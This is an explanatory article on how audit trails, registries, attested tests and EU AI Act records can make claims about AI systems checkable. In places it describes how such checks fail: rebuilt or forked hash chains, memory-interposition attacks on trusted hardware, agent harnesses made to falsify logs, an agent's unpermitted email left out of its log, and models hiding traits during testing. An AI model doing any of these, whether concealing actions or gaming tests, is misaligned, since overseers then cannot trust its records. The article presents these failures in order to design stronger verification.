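# Audit Trails, Registries, Transparency Reports and Incident Reports as Evidence in AI Governance

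## What makes a claim about an AI system checkable

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and company practices that guide how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it relies on what those organisations say about themselves, for example that they tested a model before release, that a human can overrule it, or that they report its failures. Customers, regulators and courts can seldom check these statements directly, because the models, data and internal decisions are mostly confidential. But they can sometimes see a record, such as a log, an entry in a register or a published report. How much a record proves depends on who made it, when, and who has checked it since.

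A bank that uses software to score loan applications might state on its website that "a person reviews every loan refusal". This is a declaration, meaning a statement by a developer or user of AI that it follows some practice, offered without evidence that others can inspect. The statement may well be true, but a refused applicant cannot tell whether the bank has careful reviewers or none at all. It is also unclear what would count against the statement, because "reviews" could mean that a loan officer reread the file or that someone pressed a button under a list of forty names. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on whose likelihood evidence and arguments can bear. To meet that definition, the bank would first need to reword its statement as something it could be caught breaking, such as "Before we send a refusal,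 a loan officer opens the file and has the power to change the outcome".

Next the bank starts to keep an internal record of each refusal, with the application number, the model version, the score, the reviewer's name, when she opened and closed the file, and her decision. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) states the general rule that controls must generate verifiable artefacts instead of relying on "declarative compliance statements". Managers can now learn, for instance, that one branch overturns a tenth of the software's refusals and another overturns none. But the record still belongs to the bank, so a manager who finds sixty refusals without a review can invent the sixty missing entries.

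In the third stage, the bank makes its log tamper-evident, so that a checker can detect a later change even if nothing prevents it. Such logs usually use cryptographic methods that tie each entry to the one before it. Rewriting a row then breaks the chain, and rows added on Friday carry Friday's date, provided the bank does not also control the clock. These methods do not ensure that the reviewer read the file.

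At the fourth stage, someone independent tests the record. A good auditor would probably start with a list that the reviewers do not keep, such as the refusal letters the bank sent, and look for each letter in the log. She would then check a sample of files, interview reviewers, and perhaps submit some applications with planted errors to see whether anyone notices.

Independent audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use this to define four assurance levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The lowest level is an assessment of one system, typically lasting a few weeks, in which the auditor relies on written statements from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible,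 and that audits at the lower two can find honest errors but are less likely to find fraud. A light audit of the bank might well discover reviews that a software fault had skipped, but it would be much less likely to catch staff who fabricated them.

### The six instruments

The loan log is one of several kinds of record, and a checker needs to know which question they can answer with each kind and when each is made.

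A risk assessment is a documented judgement of what harm a system could cause, how likely that harm is, and what the organisation has done about it. The organisation should write it before the system is used and update it afterwards. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites US rules for medical devices, under which makers keep a "design history file" containing a hazard analysis that they must update as new risks come to light.

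A registry records which systems exist and who is responsible for them. An internal model registry is an organisation's own inventory, while a public register is an inventory that a public authority keeps or receives and that is at least partly open to the public. *AGL-1* (2026), a design for governing AI inside companies, lists what an inventory entry typically contains: owner, business purpose, model provider, data sources, risk tier, approved uses and deployment status. An organisation should make the entry before using the system and update it as the system changes.

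Developers usually publish a transparency report when they release a model, before most of its use has taken place. In it, they describe what they are prepared to tell outsiders about the model, its tests, its risks and its safeguards.

Two kinds of record are created while a system is in use. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what the system and the people responsible for it did, detailed enough to reconstruct events, much like an airliner's flight data recorder. A human-oversight record is narrower. It holds evidence of what a reviewer saw, decided and changed, which helps show whether a person exercised any judgement. The bank's claim depends on this second kind of record.

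An incident report describes what went wrong and how the organisation responded. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a limit set for it, though the exact definition varies between laws. A near miss, which could foreseeably have led to harm or a breach but did not, may or may not count as an incident, depending on the law.

One piece of software can hold several of these kinds of record. *Traccia* (2026) describes a platform on which compliance officers enrol AI agents in a registry, approve or reject flagged activity from a queue, and log incidents by severity. The platform stores these governance records separately from the raw traces of what the agents did, and it deletes the traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan. An approval could therefore remain on record after the trace is deleted, and a later checker might be unable to find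 out what the officer approved.

### Eight tests

Eight properties determine whether any of these instruments counts as evidence. The first five concern the record, and the other three concern the people around it.

| Test | The record passes if |
|---|---|
| Truth at entry | The entry was accurate when someone made it |
| Completeness | Nothing that belongs in the record is missing |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the record since its making |
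| Attribution | Each action leads back to a particular model, agent or person |
| Timeliness | The entry dates from the event, and reaches a checker while it still describes the system in use |
| Access | Someone outside the organisation can inspect it in enough detail to test the claim |
| Independence of the checker | The checker does not depend on the organisation for the verdict's content or publication |
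| Consequence for failure | A failed check leads to a correction or a cost |

Drug manufacturers have worked with a similar list for years. According to the National Law Review's summary of its draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted data to be attributable, legible, recorded at the time, original or a true copy, and accurate. A rise in lapses found at inspections prompted the final version, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (current good manufacturing practice). The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) describes what inspectors had been finding since 2014: firms that disabled audit trails during inspections, people who signed batch records without having done the review, and entries for work that never took place. The signed but unperformed reviews are the same problem as the bank's. The FDA's list can be limited to the record because inspectors with legal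 powers enforce it. Many AI systems have no such inspectors, so the last three tests need to be stated.

A record can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the bank sends 1,000 refusal letters in March and its tamper-evident log holds 1,000 matching reviews, each with a named officer and a time earlier than the letter. The log seems to pass the tests of completeness, integrity, attribution and timeliness. But it also records how long each file was open, and the median is four seconds. If "reviewed" means that somebody considered the application, most of those entries were probably false when the officers made them, and the log has preserved them unaltered. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) argues that, before a consequential action goes ahead, institutions should demand independently attested evidence that its preconditions hold. The bank could hold back each letter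 until a second source, such as the document viewer's log, showed that the officer had opened the payslips. Anyone checking the reviews would then have to trust the second source instead, which is an improvement if the reviewers do not control it.

The April log has the opposite problem. The reviewers are now conscientious and every entry is accurate, but there are only 940 entries for 1,000 letters, because an old batch process sends sixty refusals straight to the printer. Nothing in the log is wrong, so the gap shows up only when the log is compared with a count from another source. Brundage and colleagues (2026) describe the same failure at the scale of a company as "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the most visible system, correctly finds it well controlled, and misses a riskier one elsewhere. Incident reports can also be incomplete, because developers have an incentive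 to report mainly good news. As Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020, regular sharing of incidents can show that an organisation finds and admits some of them, but showing that the reports are complete would need other evidence.

Whether a claim can be checked also depends on when the evidence was collected. *Soei* (2026), a paper on evidence from AI agents that write software, states that history nobody captured at the time "cannot be reconstructed for an audit later". Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound audit conclusion about a frontier AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it. If the bank replaces its scoring model in May, the March audit describes a system the bank no longer uses.

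Auditors with more access tend to have less independence. Raji and colleagues observe that outside auditors typically see only a model's outputs, whereas a company's own auditors can reach the training data and intermediate models but report to their employer. Most of them worked at Google, and they were proposing internal audits, so they had reason to stress what insiders can see, but their point seems right. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead proposes giving outsiders deep access to confidential material under strict safeguards. Who pays these auditors also matters, and the paper cites Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

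A release from the PCAOB (2025), the board that oversees auditors of US listed companies, describes a rule for electronic information that a company receives from outside sources and gives to its financial auditors. The auditors must evaluate whether the information is reliable, which includes understanding where it came from and how the company handled it, and carrying out tests. By the same reasoning, a spreadsheet that the bank exports from its log is weaker evidence than the log.

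A record's usefulness also depends on what happens after it is checked. Suppose the auditor reports the sixty unreviewed refusals. If the bank has to reopen them, or a regulator can fine it, the record has been of some use. If no one acts on the report, the sixty applicants are no better off, even though the record may have passed the other tests. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the ability to verify claims would not be enough without agencies that align developers' incentives with the public interest.

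### From principles to records

Interest in checkable claims about AI grew out of disappointment with unchecked ones, such as the many ethical principles that companies, governments and professional bodies issued in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) counted 84 sets of guidelines, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies (19) and government agencies (18) issued the most. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, but the documents differed on what to disclose. Their suggestions included source code, a system's limitations and investments in AI. More generally, the documents differed on how to put any of the principles into effect.

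Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that AI development had no proven methods for turning principles into conduct. Medicine does this through ethics committees, licensing and sanctions, and AI had no comparably strong means of holding anyone to account. He also reported the charge that many AI ethics initiatives, particularly those with industry sponsors, were virtue signalling meant to delay regulation, and found it "difficult to dismiss". *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting principles into practice, called the gap between the two large.

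*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggested that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the uses it does not suit, the test data, and its performance for different groups of people. The sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, disclosed that a much larger share of the program's "smiling" verdicts were wrong for older men than for other groups. It also named the public dataset behind the figure, so anyone with access to the model could in principle repeat the test. A bare statement that the model is fair could not be checked this way. Because a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, Mitchell and colleagues also wanted other checks, including third-party audits.

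In 2020, Raji and colleagues proposed an internal audit process that produces documents at each stage of development. The same year, Brundage and colleagues included audit trails, outside auditing and incident sharing among ten recommendations, partly in response to accusations of "ethics washing".

Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve, but checking whether it followed the plan requires a record of what it did. Most such efforts were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that there was still a gap between high-level calls for traceability and the concrete, tamper-evident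 logging that would let organisations show how they choose, adapt and deploy models.

The main objection to relying on records is that an organization can produce more of them without changing its conduct. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) uses the term "governance theatre" for policy documents that accumulate without matching enforcement. The bank could hire people solely to produce log entries. Its claim would look far better supported and a regulator might relax, but a refused applicant's chances would be no different. This is arguably worse than a claim with no records behind it, which nobody would mistake for proof.

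Still, the four-second reviews are visible only because the bank kept a log. Mumtaz and colleagues also distinguish missing safeguards from those that exist inside an organisation but leave no visible trail, and an outsider cannot tell the two apart without a record. Neither point shows how often records change behaviour and how often they change only the paperwork. Answering that empirical question would require evidence of whether anyone made a different decision because somebody kept or checked a record.

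## Tamper-evident audit trails and internal model registries

If an organisation wants others to be able to check its decisions about a model, it has to record them as they happen, in a form it cannot secretly change later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, by Victor Ojewale and two colleagues at Brown University, proposes in detail how to do this. One of its examples is a bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows the chatbot's advice, and the bank's underwriters later tell him that the recommended mortgage does not suit his income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was answering customers that day, what instructions it had been given, and who had approved it. In many companies, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

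### What the trail records

The proposal is to send all of this to one log, in which every record has the same core fields: the time, the system and person responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the event, model, dataset and deployment. Each record also has space for free-form details, two hashes (short fingerprints of data, explained below) that link it to the previous record, and an optional digital signature.

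Software writes most of the records. Training code adds one when a training run starts, when a test finishes and when it saves a copy of the model. Deployment tools add one when a model goes live, when its settings change and when the bank offers it to more customers. Monitoring tools add one when an incident opens or closes. Managers and compliance staff write the remaining entries, which are approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose) and attestations, such as a statement that the company had a licence for its training data. Each of these entries records who made the decision, the reason and any conditions, and refers to supporting documents. An organisation can add its own rules, for example that no high-risk model may go live without an earlier approval in the log.

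The Brown group also wrote a small open-source Python library. A developer attaches it to a training script with a few lines of code. A second component in the web server logs hashes of each request and answer. Managers enter the details of an approval through a command-line tool. A function in the library recomputes the hashes and reports the first mismatch.

The paper contains no measured evaluation, such as timings, attempts to tamper with the log, or a trial with auditors or a working company. It returns to the mortgage case and lists the records that investigators would find. This is a reasonable argument for the choice of fields, but not evidence that a busy bank would fill them in properly. The paper calls for field experiments on whether an available audit trail changes what people do.

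### Tying a decision to a model version

An approval is of little use if nobody can tell which model it covers, so companies keep track of this in an internal model registry. MLflow and Weights & Biases, which *Traccia* reviews, store model files, training settings and dataset versions so that an engineer can confirm that the model in production is the one the company tested. Neither product tracks what a model does once it is answering users, which is one reason to keep an audit trail as well.

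Suppose the bank's registry has an entry for "mortgage-assistant-v3", and a manager's approval gives that name in its model field. If the name is the only link between the two records, the link is weak, because the name is just a label, which in the Brown library the developer types into the training script. An engineer could retrain the model on Tuesday and save it under the same name, and Monday's approval would appear to cover the retrained model.

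The registry entry should therefore also hold a hash of the model file, so that an approval linked to the entry identifies exactly one file. If the file in production has a different hash, it is not the file the manager approved. Settings need to be tracked too, because an unchanged model can behave very differently under new instructions, so the Brown design gives prompts, document indexes and safety policies their own version numbers.

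A bank that rents a model over the internet never sees the model file, so it cannot check the file itself. *IMMACULATE* (2026) suggests that the provider publish a hash of the model at launch and save some of the intermediate numbers computed for each answer. An auditor could then pose as a customer, identify herself after receiving an answer, and demand proof that the promised model produced it.

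### Hashes, signatures and chains

A cryptographic hash function takes any piece of data, from a single word to an entire model file, and returns a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice in these systems, returns 256 bits (32 bytes), which programmers usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one comma changes the output completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Someone who has kept only the 32 bytes can therefore tell years later whether a file has changed.

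A hash does not show who produced the data, so designers often add a digital signature. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Her software computes the signature from the private key and the document's hash, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the document. A valid signature shows that somebody holding the private key signed exactly these bytes, but the contents may still be false, and a thief may have used the key.

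To protect a whole log, the software includes the previous hash whenever it computes a new one:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the Brown library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Each hash depends on every record up to that point.

The table below shows five records from the bank's trail, with invented hashes cut to four characters. The last column shows the trail after someone at the bank has altered record 3 so that the manager appears to have approved the chatbot for all customers.

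| | Record | Original hash | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank registers a dataset of customer transcripts | 4c1f | 4c1f |
| 2 | Test of version 3: 6% of answers wrong | a907 | a907 |
| 3 | Manager approves version 3 for 500 customers (altered to "all customers") | 83d2 | 6e9b |
| 4 | Version 3 goes live | 1be6 | c274 |
| 5 | Bank opens version 3 to all customers | f05a | 29ad |

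If the forger changes only the text of record 3, a checker who recomputes its hash gets 6e9b, while the log still holds 83d2. If he also replaces the stored hash with 6e9b, record 4 fails the check, because its hash covers the old value, 83d2. So he has to replace the hashes of records 4 and 5 too.

An operator who alters a record can rebuild the rest of the chain to match, because the hash function is public and fast. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured hash-chained recording at about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, a rate at which an operator could rebuild a chain of five million records in under two minutes. Any verifier will accept the rebuilt chain because it is consistent. Signatures do not help if the operator also controls the signing key.

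He cannot change a copy of f05a that someone else holds. If the bank sent that hash to an outside auditor after record 5, she can recompute the chain, get 29ad, and know that something in the first five records has changed. She does not need a copy of the log from that day. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, likewise notes that only an external copy of the latest hash would expose a full rewrite of its log by someone who controls the database.

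Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested how much tampering a chain reveals without such a copy. They edited or deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000, without rebuilding the rest of the chain. The checks exposed nine of the ten changes but missed the one to the final record, which has no later record to check it against. They also created ten forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to a different party. The chain exposed none of them, because each version is internally consistent. Publishing hashes on a public blockchain exposed all ten.

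These results contradict the claim in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the log. If someone removes the newest records, the shorter chain still verifies. An auditor needs a later record or a published hash to detect the removal.

A company can publish its hashes through a timestamping service or a public log, but both sides of any future dispute have to trust whoever runs it. Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a public blockchain when the parties haven't agreed on whom to trust, and concede that the alternatives may be cheaper and simpler when they have. They estimate that publishing one hash for every 100 records would cost $2.30 per 100,000 records on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The company can still rewrite any record newer than the last published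 hash, which at one record per second leaves a window of up to 100 seconds.

### Proving one record among a million

Merkle trees solve two problems that hash chains have. To check a single record against the last hash of a chain, an auditor needs every later record, which is slow and shows her far more of the company's business than she asked to see.

The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The company publishes this last hash, called the root. If the log has four records, A, B, C and D, the company can prove to an auditor that C is among them without showing her the other three. It gives her C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. She hashes C, joins the result to D's hash and hashes again, then joins that to the combined hash of A and B and hashes once more. If the result matches the published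 root, C was in the log when the company published the root.

In a Merkle tree, doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof that a record is included. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, proving that a record is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a hash chain, an auditor would need half a million records on average.

Tamper-evident logs have long been used outside AI, so there is little doubt that the mathematics is sound or that the technique can work at scale. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites, uses Merkle trees and now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). Its logs can provide a short proof that today's log adds to yesterday's without changing earlier entries.

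### Inventories of a training run

A registry entry identifies a model file but does not necessarily show what went into it. An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, software and settings used to build a model, along with any earlier model it was built from. Developers often write these lists themselves, and the structured format does not verify what they declare. Some tools generate the list later from a model's published description, but they cannot verify that description.

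*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) assigns record-keeping to the training platform. A developer uploads the data, model and settings through a restricted interface. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting inventory with its own key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature and compare a model file with the hash in the inventory.

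Generating the inventory took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per run. Training took 13 to 231 seconds, so the overhead was about 3% for the shortest runs and 0.2% for the longest. These were small jobs on a single machine, so they are weak evidence about the overhead for a model that takes months to train.

The buyer of a model no longer has to trust its developer, but does have to trust whoever runs the platform and holds the signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. Developers cannot run their own code and can choose only from approved workflows for classification and regression in TensorFlow, a machine-learning toolkit. This excludes most work on large language models. The platform also doesn't check the quality of the data, so if someone poisons a dataset but keeps its format correct, the inventory will still carry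 a valid signature.

Other designs let developers train on their own machines. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), software hashes the model's state at intervals during training, and a checker later recomputes selected stretches to see whether they lead to the same result. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies a similar idea to cases where a customer pays another company to adapt a model. In its cost model, based on a 100-step run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replaying a sample of steps cost about one-twentieth as much as a full audit, though sampling can miss deviations that fall between the chosen steps.

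### Tests inside protected hardware

Outsiders also cannot tell whether a test result in a registry came from running the stated test on the stated model. Developers are reluctant to hand over their models, and auditors are reluctant to hand over their questions because a developer could use them to prepare the model for the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the model and the questions inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents.

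First, the hardware uses a built-in key to sign an attestation, a statement containing a hash of the software it is running. The developer and auditor each check this statement before sending in the encrypted model and test. When the test has finished, the hardware signs a second statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and this statement goes into a public log. Customers who later use the model inside similar hardware can get proof with each answer that it came from the model that received that score.

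The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on ordinary processors without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The protected system therefore cost 2.2 times as much as similar hardware without protection, and about 48 times as much as a graphics processor, which most people would use to run such a model. The paper gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the cost on unprotected ordinary processors divided by the cost on a graphics processor. The paper estimates that the overhead could be as low as fivefold for a finished system on graphics processors with built-in protection.

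Everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon, and anyone who can open the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which researchers placed a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots and extracted secrets from protected memory. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the chip maker AMD said that physical attacks were outside the scope of its protection and that it planned no mitigation. A guarded data centre makes such attacks harder, but a developer that runs the test on its own servers has the easiest access to the machine, and its claim is the one in question. If it extracted the signing key, it could attest to any score it liked.

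Even with better hardware, an attested score can show that a particular model passed a particular test, but not that the model has no hidden objectives. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model which hides a trait during testing produces the same results as a model without it.

### Unchanged records can be false or incomplete

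Hashes and signatures don't help when a record was false from the start, as with the loan officers' four-second reviews, or when nobody made one.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with AI agents that write software. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that passes the model's instructions to other tools and usually also writes the log. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and then made it falsify its log. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, yet the chain verified in all 28. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that they ran without modification, also saved records that lacked some of the model's tool requests in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

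Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that stronger cryptography cannot fix this. Suppose a company's agent sends two emails in a month, both with permission. Now suppose it also sends a third without permission, and the company leaves that email out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, as are its signatures and any hashes the company has sent to outsiders. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and unless she declines to decide, she will be wrong in one of them. A company's own log can therefore never establish that every email had permission.

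Sequence numbers are the simplest way to reveal missing records, since anyone can see that 412 is missing between 411 and 413. But they don't reveal events that an operator left out before numbering, or the loss of the newest records. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested the second case on a system that decides whether an agent may take each action. He set the system's database to confirm each record before saving it to disk, and then crashed it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that the system had already sent out. The remaining records were numbered without gaps, and every chain still verified. If one of those decisions had authorised a $450 refund, the money would have been paid with no record in the log of who allowed it.

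Shaw's remedy is to send no answer until the record is safely on disk. With this rule in place, he ran the system 70 times under 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and full disks, and sent it 155,946 requests. Every answer had a record. The only remaining mismatches were 287 logged decisions that the system never managed to send, so an auditor cannot take a recorded permission as proof that the agent acted on it. The rule also covers only requests that reach this system. An agent with another route to the mail server could send messages that never appear in the log.

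Independent capture deals with part of this problem. Dai and colleagues ran a second program outside the harness to log everything that passed between harness and model and every process the agent started. Comparing this log with the harness's own exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a harder test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. The method still depends on someone running the second program honestly. To check this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the harder test, and they matched byte for byte. The result is encouraging, but the tasks lasted seven minutes at most, and agents now often work for much longer.

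The same approach works with records that already exist. In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues consider a firm that claims a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's signed log verifies correctly and lists three such emails, but the mail gateway's log lists four. Checking the signature could not have revealed this gap, though the gap does not disprove the claim, because a member of staff may have sent the fourth email from the same account. For another email, the agent's log shows that someone clicked "confirm", but the server that issues permissions has no matching entry. If the server's log is complete, this one case refutes the firm's claim, whereas supporting the claim would require a match for every email it covers that month.

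All three logs in the example belong to the same firm, although different teams keep them. This separation helps against a faulty agent or a careless team, but much less against a firm whose management wants to deceive. Records held by a supplier, a customer or a model provider would be stronger evidence.

### The costs of keeping such records

Hashing itself takes little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that recording an event with the full set of protections took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Protecting against missing records takes more time or storage. Shaw's system, run on a laptop, could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second for each customer organisation, because every record has to wait for the one before it. That would be ample for approving loans but too slow for a large fleet of agents.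 The outside log in Dai and colleagues' experiment took up between 1.08 and 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check. *IMMACULATE* would require the provider to save about one kilobyte per token, or roughly a megabyte for a 1,000-token answer.

Privacy is a harder problem, since a log detailed enough to reconstruct events may contain customers' debts or patients' symptoms. *Mandato* (2026), another design for recording what agents do, stores hashes in place of sensitive values, and the operator can reveal a value later if a dispute requires it. Unless the software mixes in a secret random number, anyone can recover an easily guessed value, such as a date of birth, by hashing every possibility and looking for a match. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old records but keeps their hashes, so auditors can still verify the chain. They can confirm that a decision took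 place and what it was, but can no longer read the erased material behind it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* warns that companies should not treat such logs as a licence to monitor their staff.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. The Brown group suggests that a model supplier could publish signed hashes of its training records and keep the records private. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, every record has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just the keys to those three. But the auditor can read the records only if the company has kept them and hands over the keys. Otherwise, the published hashes show only that the records once existed.

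## Records required for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to keep the logs and registries described so far, but EU law will soon require some of them. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, including software for recruitment, credit scoring and policing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus on AI, postponed these duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring software.

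A hypothetical supermarket chain receives 4,000 applications for 50 warehouse jobs. It uses a program that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on how well they are likely to do the job, and recruiters read the top 200 applications. Under the Act, the company that develops and sells the program is its provider, and the chain is the deployer. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not systems that profile people. Scoring applicants in this way is profiling, so the program is high-risk even if it only prepares the recruiters' decision.

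### Who makes, keeps and can demand the records

| Record | Who makes it | How long they must keep it | Required for the ranker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Ten years, as described in the technical documentation | Yes |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Yes |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | The software, for whichever company controls the logs | At least six months | Yes |
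| Fundamental-rights assessment (Article 27) | Deployer | No period set | Only if the employer is a public body or provides public services |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider, partly with data from deployers | Ten years for the plan, no separate period for the data | Yes |

The provider has to do most of the paperwork. The supermarket chain has to follow the instructions for use, monitor how the ranker works, assign people to oversee it, and retain any logs that the chain controls.

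An employer can also become a provider unintentionally. Suppose the chain pastes its job applications into a general-purpose chatbot instead of using the ranker. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the chain takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough to exempt the developer. The chain would then have to give regulators an account of how the chatbot was developed, but would have no means of writing it.

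The market surveillance authority, a regulator that each member state appoints, is the main body that can demand these records. It can require the provider's documents, the logs and the data used to train and test the ranker. It can also see the source code if other ways of checking have failed. If one company makes both the ranker and the general-purpose model underneath it, the omnibus gives the case to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to keep data.

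The original Act let national equality bodies demand documents directly from companies, for example when investigating discrimination in hiring. Under the omnibus, they must send these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

Rejected applicants cannot demand any of these records under the Act. The employer must tell them that it uses such a system, and they can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. They can also complain to the regulator.

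### What a regulator could learn

Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse. It must then take measures against them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and keep the risk management process up to date for as long as the system is in use.

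The provider might note that the ranker could mark down people with gaps in their employment history, which would hurt more women than men. It decides that qualified women must reach the top 200 at no less than 90% of the rate for equally qualified men. The figure is 78% for the first version and 93% for a retrained one. A regulator reading this file would learn that the provider knew about the risk, what limit it set and whether the final version met it. A file that didn't mention career gaps would also be informative, because the risk is obvious.

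It would be harder to show that the provider chose 90% before it saw the results. Annex IV requires test reports to be dated and signed, but the Act does not require them to be tamper-evident, so a provider could backdate them. The provider also sets the 90% threshold itself. CEN and CENELEC are the European bodies writing technical standards for the Act. Their draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Another provider could choose 60% and perhaps still follow the standard, although a regulator could decide that 60% breaches the Act or discrimination law.

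The technical documentation covers much more. The provider must write it before selling the ranker and keep it current. It describes the ranker's purpose and version, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the source of the training data and how the provider cleaned it, and the ranker's accuracy for particular groups of people. The omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form. Many sellers of hiring software are probably small enough to qualify, so how much a regulator learns about them will depend on a form the Commission has not yet written.

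A regulator could use this file to establish what the provider intended to sell and what it had found out about the system. With the test data and the model, the regulator could also repeat the provider's tests, which would give much stronger evidence than reading the results. Tests for bias are an exception. To check whether a ranker disadvantages an ethnic group, the provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity, and the omnibus allows this under strict conditions. One of these requires the provider to delete the sensitive data when it has corrected the bias or when the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. A regulator who arrives after that can read the test report but cannot rerun the test on the same data.

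The logs should show how the ranker behaved in use. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically for three purposes: spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping deployers monitor it in operation. These purposes do not include settling an individual's complaint. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, so it does not state that the ranker's log must hold each applicant's score.

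CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, would fill in some of this. For the purposes of Article 12, it defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system in operation matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log that recorded only version numbers, settings, errors and the type of job could meet that definition, but a regulator could not tell from it where a particular applicant ranked. The draft leaves it to the provider to decide how much traceability is appropriate.

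The fundamental-rights assessment is the only record in the table that the employer writes. It describes how and how often the employer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain. The employer completes it before first use and sends the results to the regulator. None of the other records reaches a regulator without a request. But the duty covers only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. A city council that bought the ranker would have to do the assessment, as would the bank in the earlier example for its loan software, but the supermarket chain would not.

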